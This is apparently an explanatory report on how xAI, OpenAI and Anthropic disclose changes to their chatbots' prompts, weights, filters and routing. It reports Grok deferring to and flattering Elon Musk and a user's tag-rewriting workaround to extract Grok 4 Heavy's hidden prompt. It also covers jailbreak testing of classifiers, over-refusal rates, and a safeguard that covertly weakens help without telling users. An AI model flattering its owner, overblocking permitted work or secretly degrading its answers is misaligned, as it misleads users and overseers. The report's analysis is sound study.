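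Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, argued that nobody can push other companies' models into racism and Nazism by adjusting a system prompt, so if a prompt could do this to Grok, xAI had been looser about safety. His argument is compatible with xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model. With the same weights before and after, the new instructions can account for the sudden change, while the weights determine how far bad instructions can push the model. Outsiders could test Bicking's argument by giving the appended block and the same posts to Grok and to rival models through their APIs. xAI described repairs to the code and its testing, but no retraining to make the model resist such instructions.

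The published prompts affected Grok's political answers. The New York Times gave Grok's API several of xAI's historical prompts and, with each one, asked 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents when given the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, its answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, though they still leaned left on social issues such as abortion.

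If the reporters used the same model throughout, the prompts caused these differences. Testing old prompts is a better use of the repository than guessing at motives, because anyone can repeat the test. But the Times could only test the prompts it had, and its results are about political slant, so they are little help in explaining an outburst that xAI attributes to text outside the repository.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

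xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of all this, and users soon found an unrelated fault. When they asked its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. In Willison's post *Grok* (2025), he describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user asked the same question, and Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

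Willison first checked whether an instruction caused the behavior. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the description of its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. He guessed that Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. The question's wording also mattered. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. These results suggested that the behavior came from the model's weights rather than an instruction in its prompt.

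xAI agreed. By 13 July it had added a public comment to the prompt, in which it said that taking opinions from its developers' public statements was not the right policy for "a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it announced a new instruction: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) records both steps. Readers of Anthropic's archive have to guess whether a new line is a hotfix. Here xAI named the fault, the stopgap and the layer where it planned the permanent repair.

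On the same day, xAI fixed a related fault in a separate commit, according to Willison's post *xAI* (2025). Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier scandal and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's own identity, and later added the words "even when asked". Both commits match xAI's public statement, so the repository was working as promised within a week of failing.

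It is much less clear whether xAI did the retraining. Four months later, after the release of Grok 4.1, xAI was still telling Grok not to base answers on "any beliefs stated in past Grok posts or by Elon Musk or xAI". The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) lists this among the additions in a November update, so xAI had either reworded the July line or extended it to another prompt. Successful retraining should have made the instruction unnecessary, although a cautious developer might keep it anyway.

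That week the bot on X also claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld. The separate Grok chatbot said James had the better physique, so the cause of the flattery seemed to affect only X. The Verge found nothing in the published prompts that clearly explained it. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that the flattery roughly coincided with the Grok 4.1 update, whereas Musk said users had manipulated the bot. The episode makes it harder to assume that xAI had trained Grok out of deferring to its owner, but it doesn't prove that the retraining failed, because flattering Musk is a different fault from looking up his opinions.

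A test through the API would be more informative. Someone could ask Grok 4 and a later model the same questions dozens of times, with search on and the "independent analysis" line left out, and count the searches for Musk's posts. Some of xAI's instructions would still be present. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy before API requests to that model.

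### Why the published prompt can differ from the one in use

xAI appears to copy its prompts to GitHub by hand. After the July incident, Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called this process "clearly not adequate" and urged xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Jeremy Howard, who teaches machine learning, put it more bluntly in the Hacker News discussion *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, where he wrote that the repository "isn't synced with what's in prod", meaning the system that customers use. With manual updates, a commit's date shows when xAI published a text. The bot may have received it hours earlier, or never.

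xAI publishes its prompts as templates, with conditions and blanks that software fills in for each conversation, so even an up-to-date file isn't the exact text that Grok receives. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a Chinese repost of the first files, shows a template that includes a sentence about searching the web and X unless search is disabled, and a passage about remembering past chats only if memory is on. Those two switches produce four versions of the prompt, and ten independent switches would produce 1,024. Readers can see what each switch does, but not which ones were on when a user got a strange reply.

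Other code can then add text that isn't in the template, which xAI said happened on 7 July. A repository that updated automatically might not have shown this, because nobody had edited the published file. To show every change, xAI would have to publish the full text the model received, with users' private details removed.

The GitHub repository omits some products. The public learned of the prompts for characters such as Ani, a romantic companion, and a "crazy conspiracist" through a leak, when 404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing them. These prompts shape the characters' replies far more than the main prompt's rules about sources do.

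Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of Grok 4 that took longer to answer, is a less certain example. Howard passed on an anonymous subscriber's report that the model, when asked for its system prompt, replied "Unable to show system prompt" and then agreed that it had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Willison reported this as a departure from xAI's earlier openness, since Babuschkin had once written, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason".

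Willison then added two corrections. First, the refusal might have been a display fault. Grok's prompt contained XML tags (labels in angle brackets), which the app apparently failed to show properly. When another user asked Heavy to rewrite the tags with underscores, it began to print a prompt. Second, Heavy might have got even that text by searching online and finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. Willison concluded that outsiders could not tell, because xAI disclosed so little about how Heavy produced its answers. Howard maintained on Hacker News that the blocking was deliberate and that a monitoring program cut off the output partway through. Neither man had proof, so the episode is poor evidence that xAI was hiding the prompt.

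### Which versions the repository covers

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed the repository's prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, the Grok bot, and Grok Explain, a feature that explains posts on X. The repository also had the text that xAI adds to API requests. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. At that point, xAI's repository covered more of its products than Anthropic's archive, which leaves out the API.

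xAI then stopped updating it. The GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, gave the repository's last update as 18 November 2025 when the page was copied on 23 September 2026. That was one day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The company had not abandoned GitHub, since it had updated the code for X's main feed and for its programming tool on 10 September. Unless it has added prompts since then, the newest ones in the repository are more than a year old in December 2026.

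xAI released at least two models during the gap. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. As of September the repository had no prompts dated after either release, so readers could not use it to tell whether a change in those models came from a prompt edit or from retraining. Readers also could not have seen a prompt fix there in January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, because the published safety rules were then two months old. In April Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products.

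The public review that xAI promised in May 2025 also seems to have stopped. In September 2026 the repository had 66 open issues (comments or complaints from users) and 27 open proposals for changes. SourcePulse, which tracks activity on GitHub projects, had rated xAI's responsiveness "Inactive" in the spring on its page *grok-prompts by xai-org*.

xAI did publish one more set of prompts, in a separate repository. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, after users found that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to xAI's storage. Willison (2026) found the main system prompt in the code, along with one for subagents, the helpers to which the tool hands parts of a job. xAI had told the subagents not to reveal their prompt, although it had just published it. The release was a single commit, so readers could see the instructions of that day but none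 of the edits that led to them.

For the newer chat models, outsiders have mostly had to rely on copies of the system prompts that users extract from Grok. One collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, lists prompts for Grok 4.2 and its personalities. Such copies can show that an instruction exists, but rarely when xAI added it.

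## Release notes and model update announcements

Unlike Anthropic and xAI, OpenAI has no public archive of its chatbot's system prompts, so readers who want to know what it changed in ChatGPT have to start with the release notes. Most are a few sentences long. OpenAI writes them to tell customers what has improved, and they may describe the fix behind an improvement in only a word or two.

### OpenAI's two sets of notes

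OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover model launches, retirements and style changes, as well as revisions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its *ChatGPT release notes* cover the app. Entries from October 2026 include locked chats, audio uploads, virtual try-ons for clothes and a new way to pay in Vietnam.

OpenAI's ChatGPT notes and *Model Release Notes* overlap, but neither is complete. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and announced it in the ChatGPT notes, but a 22 August copy of the *Model Release Notes* has no entries between 9 July and 18 August. On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to cut "overly flattering language" for free users, people who had not signed in, and some subscribers who had used up their GPT-6 messages. That entry is in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the model notes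 kept by the outside service Releasebot, but it was not in the ChatGPT notes two days later.

Some changes in the model's behavior are easy to miss among news about the app. On 7 August, between items about search and the signed-out screen, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now makes better use of attached files when someone asks it to summarize a document or find a detail. Two weeks later it said that ChatGPT had "a better sense of your local time". Retraining could explain either change, but OpenAI could also have altered how the app passes files to the model, or started adding the time to conversations.

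The ChatGPT notes are sometimes more exact than the model notes. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that a new speech-to-text model had cut the word error rate of dictation by at least 10% for the top languages it tested. In January it described and fixed a bug that made ChatGPT Voice repeat users' custom instructions to them, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes*.

By November OpenAI also had a combined release notes page, titled *Mga note ng pag-release* in its Filipino edition. It labels each entry "ChatGPT" or "API", which helps customers see whether a change affects them but doesn't show which layer of the system changed.

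### One note with a layer and one without

On 22 January 2026 OpenAI posted a note headed "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". OpenAI said it was making the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, the version of ChatGPT's model that answers without a reasoning step, more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Only the heading mentions the system prompt. If it is accurate, the change did not need new weights, API customers should have noticed nothing, and OpenAI could have reversed the edit within hours. The note doesn't include the wording of the new prompt or give the problem with the old one.

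Nineteen days later OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time without saying which layer it had changed. It said answers would be "more measured and grounded in tone" and would put the most important information first more reliably. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). OpenAI had promised a more conversational model in January, so the more measured tone may have been a partial correction, though OpenAI did not connect the two updates.

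In its 28 May 2026 note on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI also did not say which layer of the system it was changing. It promised better pacing in practical tasks and fewer bullet points.

According to both notes, the updates applied to the API as well as ChatGPT. A new system prompt for ChatGPT would not have reached API customers, so retraining is the likelier explanation. The Decoder gives the February model's API name as gpt-5.2-chat-latest, which also fits retraining, because a name ending in "latest" normally points to the newest snapshot. This is not proof, since a model's developer can add its own text to API requests, as xAI does with Grok. An update can also change several layers at once, such as the weights and the system prompt. According to the May note, OpenAI withdrew canvas, a separate window for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 and moved its functions into the chat. That probably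 required new instructions or tool descriptions, whether or not OpenAI also changed the weights.

In a note of 16 March 2026, OpenAI described a fault but not how it had reduced it, the reverse of the January note. It said that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant and gave examples, including "You'll never believe…", that anyone who had used the model since its launch 13 days earlier could recognize. OpenAI did not mention the API, so readers lack even that clue to how it made the change.

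### A count of the model notes

OpenAI posted 31 entries in the *Model Release Notes* from 12 May 2025 to 18 August 2026. Fourteen announce a new model or its availability in a new place, four announce retirements, and four describe revisions of the Model Spec. The other nine describe changes to a model or feature that people were already using, and a reader would expect to find most fixes there.

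The table gives the rule for each count. The question about layers applies only to the nine updates, because a launch, a retirement or a revised Model Spec does not in itself change an existing model.

| What OpenAI disclosed | An entry counts if | Updates (9) | New models (14) | Retirements and Model Spec (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | OpenAI puts into words something that was going wrong in a released product; a promise of something better is not enough | 5 | 1 | 0 |
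| The layer | OpenAI says that it changed the training, a prompt, a filter, routing, serving software or a setting, or went back to an earlier snapshot | 5 | – | – |
| A measurement | OpenAI gives a figure for how well or how fast the model works; prices and usage limits do not count | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A known limitation | OpenAI lists limitations under that name, or warns that the new version may do something worse | 1 | 1 | 0 |

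OpenAI named both the fault and the layer in only two of the nine updates, the o4-mini rollback of June 2025 and a note on thinking time of 4 February 2026. Thinking time is the product setting that controls how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works before it answers. On 10 January OpenAI had shortened the Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster replies, and had accidentally shortened the Extended setting too. It restored Extended 25 days later. In both cases OpenAI was undoing a recent change, which may explain why it was so specific, since it had to say what it was undoing.

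Of the remaining seven updates, three name a fault but no layer, three name a layer but no fault, and the February update to GPT-5.2 Instant names neither. The only new-model entry that names a fault is for GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI said would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The two measurements are a claim that GPT-5.3-Codex runs about 25% faster and a set of charts comparing o3-pro with older models.

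Three entries could reasonably go the other way:

- On 12 May 2025 OpenAI improved GPT-4o's system instructions to "help ensure the image generation tool is called" when a user wants an image. ChatGPT had presumably been failing to call it, but OpenAI described only the behavior it wanted, so the entry counts for the layer and not for a fault. Counting it would raise the faults among updates from five to six.
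- The o4-mini note counts for a fault because OpenAI reported an increase in content flags. That is a symptom, and a stricter reader who wanted to know what the model had actually written would leave it out.
- The loss of canvas in May 2026 does not count as a limitation, because it concerns a feature that OpenAI was withdrawing and has no bearing on the drawbacks of the new writing style. Counting it would make two limitations among the nine updates.

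None of these choices affects the count of measurements, which is zero and is the most important figure for anyone trying to judge a fix. In 15 months of updates to existing models, OpenAI never used this page to report how often a fault occurred before and after a change.

Releasebot has six more entries, up to 16 November 2026. The newest, on a classifier that helps approved organizations find images of child sexual abuse, also appears in OpenAI's *Note de lansare*, the Romanian edition of the combined page. Only one of the six, the October update to reduce flattery, changes an existing model. OpenAI named the fault but gave no layer, measurement or limitation. The total is now ten updates, with six faults, five layers, no measurements and one limitation.

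### OpenAI's promise of May 2025

The count also tests whether OpenAI kept a promise it made on 2 May 2025, after withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o. The company admitted then that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It said it would in future tell people about changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and would include "an explanation of known limitations" when announcing incremental updates.

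OpenAI's older notes gave little detail. In August 2024, it introduced a GPT-4o update with the phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that it was still researching how to measure and describe changes in a model's behavior. That November, it published a one-sentence note announcing an update to GPT-4o mini and listing who would get the new version.

OpenAI explained limitations in the model notes for less than six weeks after the promise. On 7 June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might slightly reduce audio quality, including unexpected changes in tone and pitch, and that the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling ads, gibberish or background music. Three days later it listed several limitations of o3-pro, including a technical problem with temporary chats. No later entry up to August 2026 has such a list or warning, nor do the six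 entries that Releasebot copied after that. It is hard to believe that OpenAI knew of no drawbacks to the six updates that followed the voice update on the official page, though it may sometimes have known of none.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has announced every subtle change, because outsiders can't count the ones it didn't announce. Its notes on the February 2026 GPT-5.2 Instant update and on teaser phrases are evidence that it has, since both covered the kind of small change that OpenAI might once have made without comment.

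The model notes have large gaps, though. They have no entry for the August 2025 update that made GPT-5 warmer, with touches such as "Good question". Fla's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses* describes this change, which OpenAI said had not increased flattery in internal tests. The notes also have no entry introducing GPT-5.1, whose more conversational tone is the subject of Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), or GPT-5.2, which 9to5Mac dates to December. In March 2026 OpenAI used the page to announce the retirement of the GPT-5.1 models, which it had never introduced there.

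The model notes also omit the new default model of 5 May 2026, which asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and draws on more of a user's past chats and files, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI announced that model in a blog post and also publicized GPT-5.1, so these gaps are poor record-keeping rather than secrecy. Still, someone who relied on the model notes would have missed several of the biggest changes to ChatGPT's tone in the year after the promise.

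The thinking-time episode is a clearer lapse. OpenAI cut the Extended setting by accident and could not announce that until it noticed, but it shortened the Standard and Light settings on purpose. The *Model Release Notes* have no entry about these changes until 4 February, more than three weeks later. Users can't easily tell a change to a setting from a change to the model, as the complaints about Claude Code's lower reasoning effort showed. OpenAI could still argue that the promise doesn't cover settings because they are not part of the model.

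OpenAI seems to have announced most of its updates somewhere, as promised, but to have largely stopped explaining their limitations in the model notes.

OpenAI has also edited old entries. Between the copies of the page from 17 June and 22 August 2026, it removed a stray comma from the o4-mini note and corrected a phrase in the GPT-5-Codex-Mini note. Both edits were harmless, but OpenAI didn't mark them. The page shows only when it last changed as a whole, so a reader would need an earlier copy to notice a more important edit.

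### Fuller accounts of retraining

The most informative of the nine updates is the note of 3 October 2025 on how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress. OpenAI had been routing conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. It then trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect distress more accurately, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services when appropriate. OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant now performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions, so it would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model, to give people a helpful answer sooner.

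In this note, OpenAI explains that it changed both the weights and the routing, and why the first change allowed the second. It gives no figures to support "just as well", doesn't describe the test conversations, and doesn't say whether clinicians or software graded the answers, so readers can't tell how good the retrained model is. Even if the two models perform equally well, they could both fall short. Because OpenAI made both changes at once, a user who noticed a better or worse reply that autumn could not have known which change was responsible.

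On 27 October OpenAI extended the self-harm section of the Model Spec to cover signs of delusions and mania, with examples of safe and empathetic replies, and added a section discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant. The entry shows what OpenAI wanted its models to do, but not whether the training announced on 3 October already covered these cases or whether any model changed that day.

The model notes don't include figures, but OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post about the August 2026 update, describes an internal test with financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the new GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model for free users. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*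 points out that nobody had independently verified these figures.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the original error rate. If 25% of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses contained an error, a 68% reduction would leave 8%, but if the original rate was 5%, it would leave 1.6%. That difference would matter to someone asking about a drug or a tax deadline.

The comparison has another weakness as evidence of a fix, because OpenAI compared the updated GPT-5.6 Sol with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, not with the version of GPT-5.6 Sol it launched in July. That makes sense for subscribers who were moving from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol for quick answers. But the result combines every change between the two models, so it can't show how much the August update improved GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy.

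The post is more specific about training for users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18. OpenAI says it trained the model to avoid romantic roleplay with them and to avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships, then reinforced the training with "system-level protections", which could be filters, prompts or both. For safety evaluations, OpenAI refers readers to a system card. The post is a much better announcement than a three-sentence note, but it doesn't list the update's known limitations, which OpenAI promised in 2025 to do.

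### Model names and open weights

Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI reuses names. All nine updates in the count left the name of the model or feature in ChatGPT unchanged. After 6 August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two versions at once, because OpenAI updated the model in ordinary chats but not in Codex or ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. Someone who reported a fault in GPT-5.6 Sol that month would have had to say where they had used it. Anthropic's notes for API customers are easier to follow, because customers who see a new model ID there at least know when to test for the effects of retraining.

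Open weights, which anyone can download and run, allow a stronger check than release notes. Outsiders can compare the weights in the old and new snapshots, and if the numbers differ, the developer has changed the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases many of its models this way. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, the only open-weight release among the 31 entries.

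They can then test whether a claimed fix worked. If a developer says a new snapshot uses fewer bullet points, a tester can run both versions on the same computer with the same questions, no system prompt and no filter, and count the answers with too many bullets. If the true rates of such answers are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each version answers *n* questions, the standard error of the difference (roughly how far chance tends to move it) is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*). With rates of 10% and 5% and 100 questions, that is 3.7 percentage points, so a measured drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With 400 questions, it is 1.9 points, and the same drop would be fairly convincing.

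This test works only while both versions are available. Anyone who has downloaded open weights can keep them indefinitely, but OpenAI decides how long people can use its closed models. It removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT four months after announcing them, so anyone who wants to compare their tone in the app with a later model's needs answers saved before the removal.

Outsiders can't tell from open weights how a model behaves in the developer's own app, which may use a different snapshot or add a system prompt and filters. But comparing the old and new weights with the app can narrow down the cause of a change. If both sets of weights make the same mistake when run alone but the app no longer does, the developer probably fixed it in the prompt, a filter or another layer around the model. Outsiders could then show that a release note was wrong to credit the new model with the improvement.

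## Announcements about filters and model routing

A fix made with a filter or a router doesn't appear in a diff of the prompts, so outsiders learn about it only if the developer announces it or users run into it. OpenAI has twice had to explain such a fix after users noticed it. Anthropic publishes much more about its filters, including some error rates, but in June 2026 it released a safeguard it had designed to be invisible.

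### How a classifier blocks a reply

The most detailed accounts of a working filter come from Anthropic's researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The input classifier checks the request, and the output classifier estimates, after every token Claude writes, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

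Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content written in ordinary language. The constitution's rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote permitted and restricted requests and replies, and the researchers added translated and reworded versions. Anthropic can therefore change what the classifiers block by editing the constitution and retraining them, without changing Claude's weights.

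A lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. Because real weapons requests are rare, mistaken blocks can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests seek help with a weapon, and a filter catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. That is about 5,000 mistaken blocks, or 98% of the total. If the developer raises the threshold until the filter wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless requests, it might miss 20 weapons requests instead of 5, and 93% of its blocks would still be mistaken.

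In general, if a fraction *p* of requests is harmful, and the filter catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the fraction of blocks that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, even a very small *f* can make most blocks wrong. The first filter in the example still blocks only one harmless request in 2,000, so most people would never be blocked. A chemistry teacher would be blocked far more often, because false alarms cluster around the subjects a filter covers.

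Anthropic reported that in automated tests with new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), Claude refused over 95% of attempts with the 2025 classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of requests in Anthropic's own app and increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that used less compute and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers score conversations without acting on them. The system checks every exchange with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second check, which uses more compute. The probe can therefore be oversensitive without blocking anyone.

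These figures show how often the filter would intervene, but not how many of those interventions would be mistakes. Misses are even harder to measure, because a harmful request that gets through looks like any other in the logs. Cunningham and colleagues relied on people trying to break the system. In over 1,700 hours, nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate for ordinary traffic.

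### Names ChatGPT would not write

At the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users found that it could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it stopped partway through its answer, erased the text already on the screen and showed the error "I'm unable to produce a response". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) describes how the chat then ended and people had to open a new one. Users soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

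OpenAI first explained this to the press by saying that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". Later it said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the fault. Both statements can be true if the tool was a privacy filter with a wrong entry. Mind Matters quotes a TechCrunch report in which OpenAI confirmed that internal privacy tools had flagged Mayer's name.

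The second statement covers only Mayer, so outsiders had to work out why the other names were on the list. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, points out that many of the people listed had complained of defamation by ChatGPT. According to 404 Media, for instance, Turley wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. OpenAI therefore probably added at least some of the names to stop the model from repeating false accusations.

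The best evidence for the filter layer also came from outside OpenAI. Willison notes that the models wrote all the names normally through the API, so the block was in the ChatGPT apps and not in the weights. If OpenAI meant the block to protect Hood and Turley, it didn't cover what the same models might write about them in another company's product. It also affected everyone who shared a name with someone on the list.

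### OpenAI's safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company's next fix of this kind, routing sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models, would start within a month.

Users noticed the router before OpenAI announced it. A self-published timeline, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September, when someone posted data on X showing that ChatGPT was passing messages to an undocumented model named gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "the strong reactions" in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He said that OpenAI had started testing a safety router, that it routed each message separately, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

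"Previously undisclosed" is only partly accurate, because OpenAI had disclosed the plan but not the start of the test or the name of the model. It had also described a narrower scope. The Decoder points out that the September announcement concerned "acute distress", while Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics". Someone grieving for a pet might reasonably have thought that the September announcement didn't apply to them.

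Paying subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o were particularly annoyed. They could not turn the router off, and the app did not clearly show when it had switched models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Asking ChatGPT which model it was using helped only people who already suspected a switch. OpenAI later began putting a "Used GPT-5" note under some replies. A user quotes OpenAI's explanation of the note in a forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. The note is a much better form of disclosure because affected users see it with the reply.

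None of these statements includes the share of messages OpenAI rerouted or how often the router misclassified one. OpenAI also changed where it sent these messages within a week of Turley's post, after retraining GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations.

### Grok's image limits

In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized pictures of women and children, xAI was fairly precise about where its new limits applied. It said it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It said this applied to all users, including paying ones. According to DW, xAI also blocked the generation of such pictures through the Grok account and "in Grok in X" in places where they are illegal. A block by location is a rule outside the weights, but "technological measures" could mean a filter, a prompt line, retraining or a combination.

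### Fallback in Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, have the same weights. Anthropic gave them different names because Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers. The two differ almost entirely in their filters and routing, so a new model name doesn't always mean new weights.

At launch, Anthropic listed three areas for the new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request in the app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user. Anthropic warned that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would flag some harmless requests. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to the older model.

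That limit is much looser than the 0.05% in the January paper, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many exchanges. The scope was also far wider, since Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. When the writer tried again for the article, Fable 5 answered normally. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter in between, or something else in the conversation could have set off the first switch, since the classifiers also check memory, files and search results.

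Two months later, Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in effect a release note for a filter. Dated 7 August, it explains that the company rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could now ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the change to 6 August in Claude's apps and on Anthropic's own platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds to follow.

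Few of OpenAI's notes on model updates are this specific about the fault, the layer and the date. Even so, Anthropic gave no starting rate for the 85%, just as OpenAI gave none for its claim of 68% fewer factual errors. Anthropic also said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't say how often it failed to. A narrower filter might miss more of this research, and readers can't check whether this one does.

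By then Anthropic had also changed the routing, so blocked biology questions went to the newer Opus 5. A student who got a better answer in August might have got it from Fable 5, because the filter had become narrower, or from Opus 5, because the fallback had improved. The app labels each fallback reply with the model that wrote it, so the student could tell which model had answered. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

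The API response also names the model that answered, but Anthropic doesn't publish its default routing for each model. After a fallback, later messages in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, and only the model's name and the usage record show this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has software called Inspect that records which model produced each reply, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. This lets outside testers avoid counting an Opus answer as a Fable one.

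In June, Anthropic documented these refusals only for Fable 5. By late November, it listed six models, and their rules differ. Opus 5 answers biology questions under much the same safeguards as Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 passes dual-use biology questions to Opus 5. Anthropic is also considering "account trust signals" as it refines these safeguards, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which doesn't list the signals. Two people who send the same question to the same model might therefore get different treatment, so a single user's report of a block is weaker evidence about the filter.

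### The safeguard users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic described this safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage.

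Anthropic said it could modify the prompt, use steering vectors (which shift the numbers inside the model as it writes) or fine-tune a small part of the weights. A single safeguard could therefore change both the prompt and the weights while the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

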